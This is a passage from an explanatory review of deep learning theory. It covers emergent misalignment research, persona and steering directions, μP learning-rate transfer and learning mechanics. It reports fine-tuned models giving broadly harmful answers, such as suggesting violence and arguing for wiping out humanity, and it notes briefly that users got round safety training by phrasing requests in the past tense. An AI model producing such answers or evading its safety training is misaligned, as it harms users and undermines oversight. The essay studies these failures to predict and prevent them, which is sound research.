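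This does predict behaviour outside the training distribution, but it required training many other networks first. It also requires knowing the competing clues and shuffling each one separately, which is rarely possible with natural text. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and were all trained with the same optimiser. L probably depends on the optimiser, since networks trained with Muon and SGD can rely on a spurious feature to different degrees.

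### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a case of underdetermination in language models. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that these answers included suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly and arguments for wiping out humanity. A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise unchanged would also have fit the training data.

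The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same topics did not. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment in four model families, and alignment scores fell in all four.

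The size of the effect varies. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. On 168 unrelated prompts, 27 to 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the rate in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0 to 40.7 per cent. These rates aren't directly comparable because they depend on the questions and the model that judges the answers.

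### A few directions control the behaviour

Much of the change seems to be low-dimensional. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with the three kinds of bad advice that Haseeb and Tahir later used. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a single rank-one LoRA correction was enough to cause the misalignment. But the researchers imposed the low rank, so the result shows only that one direction can be enough, and ordinary fine-tuning may use more.

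Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) then found similar misalignment directions in the activations of separately fine-tuned models. According to Haseeb and Tahir, Soligo's team could also reduce misalignment in one model by using a direction from another.

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share components. For each of their three fine-tuned models, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the activations along that model's misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five for every model. If the rankings were random and independent, the chance of even one head being in all three top fives would be less than one in a thousand.

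They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly affect the behaviour, although this test used only nine prompts. The overlap is less surprising than the random comparison makes it seem, because all three models started from the same network and the researchers estimated all three directions from the same answers, which the medical model had written. As with the weight subspaces described earlier, a common starting point may explain much of the similarity.

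Wang and colleagues found a comparable direction in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested them by steering (adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations). Adding the most effective one, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

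But a single direction doesn't explain all of the misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found several features that had become less active during fine-tuning. Strengthening these features also made the models better aligned, but weakening them often had little effect on the original model.

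### Why not learn only the narrow lesson?

A model could learn to give bad financial advice and remain well behaved on every other subject. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found such narrow solutions by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the main finding is that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as judged by efficiency and stability.

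This fits the description-length account. A pre-trained model may already have a compact way to represent a malicious character, in which case "give malicious answers" would take fewer bits to specify than "give malicious answers, but only about money". The circuit-efficiency theory of grokking has a similar logic. But researchers made this comparison only after they had found both solutions. To make it a prediction, someone would have to estimate the description length of each solution before fine-tuning and show that models fine-tuned on new datasets learn the shorter one.

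In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that the relevant directions exist long before fine-tuning. They studied versions of the open language model OLMo-3-7B saved throughout its training. For each version, they averaged the activations for answers expressing a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and subtracted the average for answers expressing its opposite.

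Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training. Even these early directions could steer the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity with the final directions was only about 0.3. The direction for evil reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the direction for humour was still weak at the end of pre-training. The researchers observed this order but did not derive it from the training text.

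### Steering is not forecasting

Steering shows that a direction influences behaviour, but it doesn't let us predict that the direction will form or that training on bad car advice will strengthen it. Researchers found the misalignment directions after they had seen the misaligned answers.

Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before their tests of the model's answers did. Such an early warning falls between control and prediction. Like the effective dimension that signalled poor transfer in image classifiers, it could save time or catch failures that a test set misses, but researchers still have to start training and measure the network to get it. OpenAI lists anticipating the effects of particular fine-tuning datasets as a possible future use of these methods.

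Zhang and colleagues came closer to forecasting behaviour. Before fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, they recorded its activations on questions from two large sets, one about harmful requests and one about everyday topics. They then fitted a linear model to predict from these activations how harmless Qwen's answers would be after fine-tuning on insecure code or risky financial advice.

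These predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores on questions left out of the fit. That reduces the typical error by only about 11 to 29 per cent compared with always guessing the average score. Fitting the predictor also required scores from the fine-tuned model, so the result isn't a forecast for a new dataset. It does show that a model's vulnerability to particular questions is partly visible beforehand.

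In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each question's activation, before fine-tuning, lay in the space spanned by the main directions of the training prompts. Questions with more overlap later shifted in ways more similar to the training prompts. At a middle layer, a fitted curve explained 84 per cent of the variance in this similarity, compared with 3 per cent for random directions. At the last layer, the figure was only 26 per cent. The overlap can be calculated before fine-tuning, which makes it a promising input to a forecast. However, these percentages come from curves fitted to the results, and two questions can shift in similar ways without producing equally harmful answers.

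Springer and colleagues (2026) take a related approach. According to Zhang and colleagues, it predicts alignment scores from the overlap between fine-tuning directions and alignment-sensitive directions.

### What a forecast would have to get right

A useful forecast has to predict how much a model will change, which depends partly on the amount of training. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. For one model and dataset, they also found that changing the learning-rate schedule didn't clearly improve alignment without raising the loss. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually master the intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance. These findings are compatible because the loss can keep falling after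 a model has mastered its task.

The choice of model matters even more. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured changes in eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. They suggest that Qwen barely changed because LoRA altered the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also became less capable, which may have inflated its score.

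Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a correlation of 0.67 between the two, and consistent misalignment in only two of 12 models. Both of those models had more than 200 billion parameters, whereas the largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion. The two studies also measured misalignment differently, so neither establishes how size affects susceptibility.

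Predicting a single rate of misalignment isn't enough, because models with the same rate can differ in what they do. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions most studies use. The largest difference between a pair's scores on any one behaviour was typically 0.28. The standard questions can also miss a problem. On average across the eight models, fine-tuning on one set of incorrect mathematics gave a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but raised the deception score by 0.31.

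The 104 combinations of model and dataset would be a good starting point for testing forecasts. Researchers could set aside some datasets completely and predict their effects from the text and the original models alone. The predictions would need to beat a simple baseline, such as the average effect of the other datasets on the same model. Publishing predictions for new datasets before anyone fine-tunes on them would be even better. Domingues and colleagues used only one training run for each combination, so researchers would also need repeated runs to find out how much of the variation is predictable.

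### Does alignment require this understanding?

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting behaviour that the training data leave open is central to AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants.

1. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data or feedback, for example by adding examples of good answers or human preferences.
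2. The data influence behaviour only indirectly, by shaping the structures that form inside the model.
3. Models with different internal structures can perform equally well in training but generalise differently, so good test results don't guarantee safe behaviour in new situations.

They conclude that developers need a theory of how data shape structure and how structure shapes generalisation. Emergent misalignment supports the concern about indirect effects, because developers could read every line of the insecure code and find no instruction to be malicious elsewhere.

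Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that removing underdetermination might not solve the problem. Even if the intended behaviour fits the data best, training may favour a simpler solution that fits slightly less well. This follows from the free-energy formula if SGD behaves like Bayesian learning, which is uncertain. In support, they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025), in which transformers approached a simpler solution before settling on a more complex and accurate one. But in that experiment the simpler solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the training tasks. The result supports the claim that simplicity matters, but not the claim that simple solutions are usually the dangerous ones.

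One objection is that developers don't need such a theory, because machine learning has advanced mainly through experiment and alignment might do the same. Work on emergent misalignment gives this view some support. Researchers discovered the problem by testing models, and OpenAI took a model trained on insecure code and removed the measured misalignment by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code.

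Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers built steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures and temperatures. This analogy shows that theory can become necessary, but doesn't show that it will for neural networks. The failures of the standard misalignment questions are more direct evidence, because they show that a model can pass a test and still have changed in a way the test doesn't cover. Broader tests would catch more of these changes, but nobody can test every situation where people will use a model.

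Another objection is that the necessary understanding is out of reach, so effort would be better spent on safeguards during use and on policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that sparse autoencoders have already found much interpretable structure in large models, though they accept that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. Their evidence is stronger for finding structure in a trained model than for predicting it. For example, the toxic persona feature helped explain how fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o, but researchers identified it only by comparing the model before and after.

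## How much of this understanding is realistic in the next few years?

We can grade our understanding of neural networks in three steps, by how early it lets us predict what training will produce:

- Monitoring means reading structure from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.
- Extrapolation means using runs of smaller models to forecast an aggregate quantity, such as the loss, for a large one.
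- Derivation means working out from the data and training settings which structures and behaviours a large model will acquire, before anyone trains it.

Monitoring and extrapolation already work for some purposes and will probably improve within a few years. Derivation works for small networks and for a few parts of larger systems, such as the geometry of word embeddings. Even its advocates expect derivation for whole language models to take much longer.

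### Monitoring a model as it trains

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study how behaviour develops during training instead of only correcting finished models. Some of their best examples come from checkpoints. Induction circuits form abruptly early in a language model's training, as its in-context learning improves. A smooth total loss can also hide sudden gains in particular skills, which appear when researchers split the loss by type of example. In one experiment, researchers changed when a model developed an internal representation of sentence structure and confirmed that this development led to a later jump in grammatical ability, which is much better evidence than a correlation between the two.

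But a structure that looks meaningful may not be. Sparse autoencoders find plausible features even in networks with random weights. Researchers found that neurons that respond to a single class, which had seemed a promising way to understand networks, harm performance and are left over from early training. Developers can therefore monitor structures that someone has already identified and tested, but their measurements might not detect an unfamiliar one.

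Predicting which passages a large model will memorise word for word, given a dataset in a fixed order, is a harder test. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried to make these predictions from smaller models and from partly trained versions of the large model. The partly trained versions gave better predictions, but still not good enough ones, and the researchers list the problem as open.

### Transferring the learning rate

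Extrapolation works best for the total loss, which developers routinely forecast from smaller runs. They have also had some success forecasting benchmark scores. Theory's clearest practical success, however, is a rule for choosing the learning rate.

The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider (has more neurons per layer). Testing ten learning rates on a large model would take ten full-sized training runs. The compute needed for a run grows roughly with the square of the width, so ten runs at one eighth of the width use only about 16 per cent of the compute of one full-sized run. Developers can save most of the compute if they can work out the best learning rate for the wide model from the best one for the narrow model.

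In 2021, Greg Yang and colleagues proposed a way to do this called maximal update parameterisation, or μP. In a network of width C, a neuron takes a weighted sum of C inputs, each of size about 1. The optimiser Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate, η, at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. Because the gradient depends on the inputs, these changes tend to push the neuron's output in the same direction, so together they change it by about ηC. With η = 0.001, one step changes the output by about 0.26 at width 256 and about 4.1 at width 4,096. Making η proportional to 1/C keeps the change the same at both widths. If 0.001 is best for the narrow network, the rule gives 0.0000625 for the wide one.

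The rule, μP, comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks. In that limit, some choices of scale make training unstable and others leave it in the lazy regime. μP lets the features change as much as possible while keeping training stable.

According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025), many developers of open language models have used versions of μP. Commercial developers probably use similar methods. Llama 4's developers used an internal technique called MetaP, and configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that its developers used μP.

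### Why does the transfer work?

The theory implies that the best learning rate, suitably scaled, converges as width grows, but it doesn't establish how quickly, and the speed can matter. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) used μP to train two-layer networks on an index model and found that the best learning rate for widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks.

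They suggest that transfer usually works because of low-dimensional structure. They smoothed the training path to remove oscillations like those in Song and colleagues' experiments. For each weight matrix, they then separated the few directions that reduced the loss most from the others. In transformers of different widths, the top directions reduced the loss by almost the same amount. The other directions contributed more in wider networks, but the top ones still provided most of the total reduction. If the top directions largely determine the best learning rate, a narrow network is enough to find it.

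This explanation is a conjecture with supporting measurements, and it may depend on the optimiser. Ghosh and colleagues found that the loss reduction was spread over many more directions under Muon. The explanation also doesn't give the best learning rate in advance, so developers still need the small runs.

Kosson and colleagues question μP's explanation more directly. μP assumes that each update lines up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows as √C. The researchers found that this held only briefly in language-model training before the factor fell to about 1 at every width. This means that weights should change by the same proportion per step in wide networks as in narrow ones, whereas μP prescribes smaller proportional changes in wide networks.

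Weight decay corrects the mismatch. Under AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, the proportional change per step eventually settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. If the network becomes 16 times wider and μP divides η by 16, the proportional change falls to a quarter. The version of weight decay that works best with μP in practice also multiplies λ by 16, which cancels the reduction. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP helps mainly because wide networks start with smaller steps, and that developers could get most of the benefit from a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually.

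Other work sets limits on the rule. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that the first formal proof of transfer across widths covers only linear networks. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports disagreement about whether learning rates also transfer across depth. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that μP doesn't directly cover training on more data. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that μP's benefit appears mainly early in training, which agrees with Kosson and colleagues' account.

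Learning-rate transfer shows that theory can lead to a useful rule before anyone fully understands why the rule works. Finding similar rules for other settings is a realistic goal for the next few years.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginning of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would be analogous to physics, describing how average quantities change during training without tracking every weight. They point out that researchers know the exact rule by which a network learns and can record everything that happens inside it, so the obstacle is complexity rather than missing information.

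One of their better examples concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. When researchers train a network on the full dataset at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature s by 1 − ηs. If s is above 2/η, this factor is below −1 and the oscillations grow, until other features of the loss push the network back towards flatter regions. (The earlier example with the loss 50x² + ½y² was exactly at this limit, with s = 100 and η = 0.02.) We can therefore predict before training that doubling the learning rate should halve the final sharpness. But nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

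Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade. Three of them are especially important for derivation.

Theorists need solvable models that combine the nonlinear training dynamics of deep linear networks with the nonlinear functions that kernel methods can learn. They have solved a few special cases but have not found a general framework.

Researchers also need a theory of natural data. They hope that a small set of statistics determines most of what a network learns, as the co-occurrence matrix does for word2vec. Nobody knows what the equivalent statistics are for a transformer, or whether they change during training.

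The remaining problem is defining what counts as a feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores its character count along a curve in six dimensions, which we could describe as one feature or several. A theory can't predict which features will form until researchers have a rule for such cases.

The ten-year horizon applies to these problems, not to a complete account of a language model. Simon and colleagues say that building up to language models will be difficult and take a long time. In the near term, they hope for useful theories of individual parts of training.

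### Reasons for doubt

Theorists have studied neural networks for decades without producing such a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers can now measure much more, and that the field has grown. These are good reasons not to treat past failure as decisive, but they don't show that ten years will be enough.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper makes a better case that some theory exists than that it is useful. The reviewer says that most of the work explains known results after the fact, and that even μP, the main exception, can be derived by experiment or from a toy model. The reviewer partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after reading more of the research that led to μP. The reviewer accepted that this research had made cumulative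 progress and correct predictions, but still thought a theory of generalisation and learned features was far from established.

Another objection is that equations for weights and gradients are too far removed from a model's behaviour. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and argue that we need all three. The analogy also supports the sceptics, since physics has not made psychology predictable. The reviewer adds that learning mechanics doesn't aim to explain the algorithm inside a particular network, so it couldn't be used to audit one. That seems too pessimistic about simple cases, because the theory of word2vec predicts particular directions, but it's a fair description of what theory can currently do for language models.

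Some researchers think what's missing is a theory of data. A commenter on the review argues that learning theory is now sophisticated but still can't explain the most advanced language models, which suggests that the important complexity is in the data. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it's unclear how to derive that similarity from the three tasks' loss functions. The reviewer replies that there may be no adequate theory of data either, and that generalisation also depends on the network and how it is trained. The experiments with Muon and SGD support this last point, since the two optimisers produced different behaviour from the same data.

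*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response by a researcher in the field, also finds no satisfying theory of data and names single-index models as the closest attempt. But these models describe a simple task rather than the structure of images or text.

Some interpretability researchers have responded to these difficulties by becoming more pragmatic. Simon and colleagues say the field has recently split into an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular problems. The pragmatic approach has produced useful tools without a full theory. In the discussion below the first review, the reviewer says that at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production, and that these came from simple models of superposition.

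Biderman and colleagues accept that developers need quick fixes, but argue that these often leave the cause in place. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The images became more varied, but the model was as biased as before. Safety training can be similarly fragile, since further fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it and users have got round it by putting a request in the past tense.

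### Other research programmes

Biderman and colleagues propose to measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model, intervene when training goes wrong, and finally design training to produce the properties they want. They warn that none of these abilities proves understanding, because researchers can make predictions by fitting a curve and find a good training recipe through a long search.

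Their example of a design problem shows how far away derivation is. Suppose developers want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official employment statistics do. Matching those proportions in the training images isn't enough. No known training method reliably gives the desired result, even though it is a single, measurable property and much simpler than honesty.

Existing theories might be able to explain how OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, learns. It seems to learn spatial dimensions one after another. Its early predictions are approximately the best flattened versions of its final ones, as PCA would produce. This resembles greedy low-rank learning, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the theory explains it. A good test would be to calculate from the protein data when and in what order the network should learn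 the dimensions, then check this by retraining it with different starting weights or another optimiser.

The *Learning Theory* agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separates established problems from questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work. One established problem is to map which training conditions lead to which kinds of solution, possibly using the training loss and local learning coefficient as coordinates. One of the newer questions is whether a few variables, such as the effective dimension of representations, obey equations that predict how training will turn out. For linear networks, the equations for each mode's strength already do this, so the main gap is in large nonlinear models.

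AISI also asks how to extend such equations to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. Most existing theories assume a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the data change as the model improves, as if the matrix C in a linear network moved while W was approaching it. This gap is serious because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

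*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan that depends on monitoring instead of derivation. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by calculating the rate from its weights, without waiting to see it happen. A test of one million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

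ARC already has a method that estimates the average output of a fully connected network with random weights more efficiently than running it on sample inputs. Training adds structure that can make such estimates wrong, so ARC plans to detect each structure as it forms and use it to correct the estimate. Inspecting only the finished model might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. That is the worst case, though, and ordinary training may never make an algorithm so hard to find.

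The plan is at an early stage. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the step that identifies structure and has spent little time on realistic data. The researcher thinks it would be a serious warning sign if ARC kept failing to find good simple examples.

### Can AI systems speed up the theory?

AI systems can now produce original mathematics, and learning theory has many well-defined problems for them to work on. They could try to extend the proof of learning-rate transfer beyond linear networks, or to complete Montanari and Wang's argument, which rests partly on simulations. They could also run many experiments on small networks, which need little compute. Progress on solvable models could therefore be much faster than in the past.

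Simon and colleagues think that, at least for a time, breakthroughs are more likely to come from humans working with AI than from AI alone. They disagree with people who argue that AI will understand itself before humans do, which would make human work on theory pointless. They add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. Biderman and colleagues similarly warn that if nobody can follow the research, automation may produce better models faster without making their failures more predictable.

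Even a large supply of correct proofs would leave several obstacles, including a lack of definitions. For example, ARC would like to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned this into a precise mathematical conjecture. An AI system could suggest definitions, but researchers would need experiments to find out which are useful.

A theorem can also be correct but not apply to the networks people train. Kosson and colleagues measured real networks and found that μP's assumption about alignment fails soon after training starts, which no proof about μP would have revealed.

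Researchers can make these measurements on models such as Pythia because their developers released checkpoints and training data, but companies rarely release either for their most capable models. Outsiders can't even be sure which of those models used μP.

The cost of large runs may be the hardest obstacle to remove. To test whether a change in the data alters a behaviour, researchers should train several models on each version of the dataset, varying only the random seed. Four versions and five seeds would take 20 full-sized runs. Smaller models are cheaper, but they are a reliable guide to larger ones only if the behaviour changes predictably with size. Near the point where a new ability appears, an average over seeds might not describe any single run. Biderman and colleagues note that runs with different seeds can then fall into separate groups that generalise in different ways.
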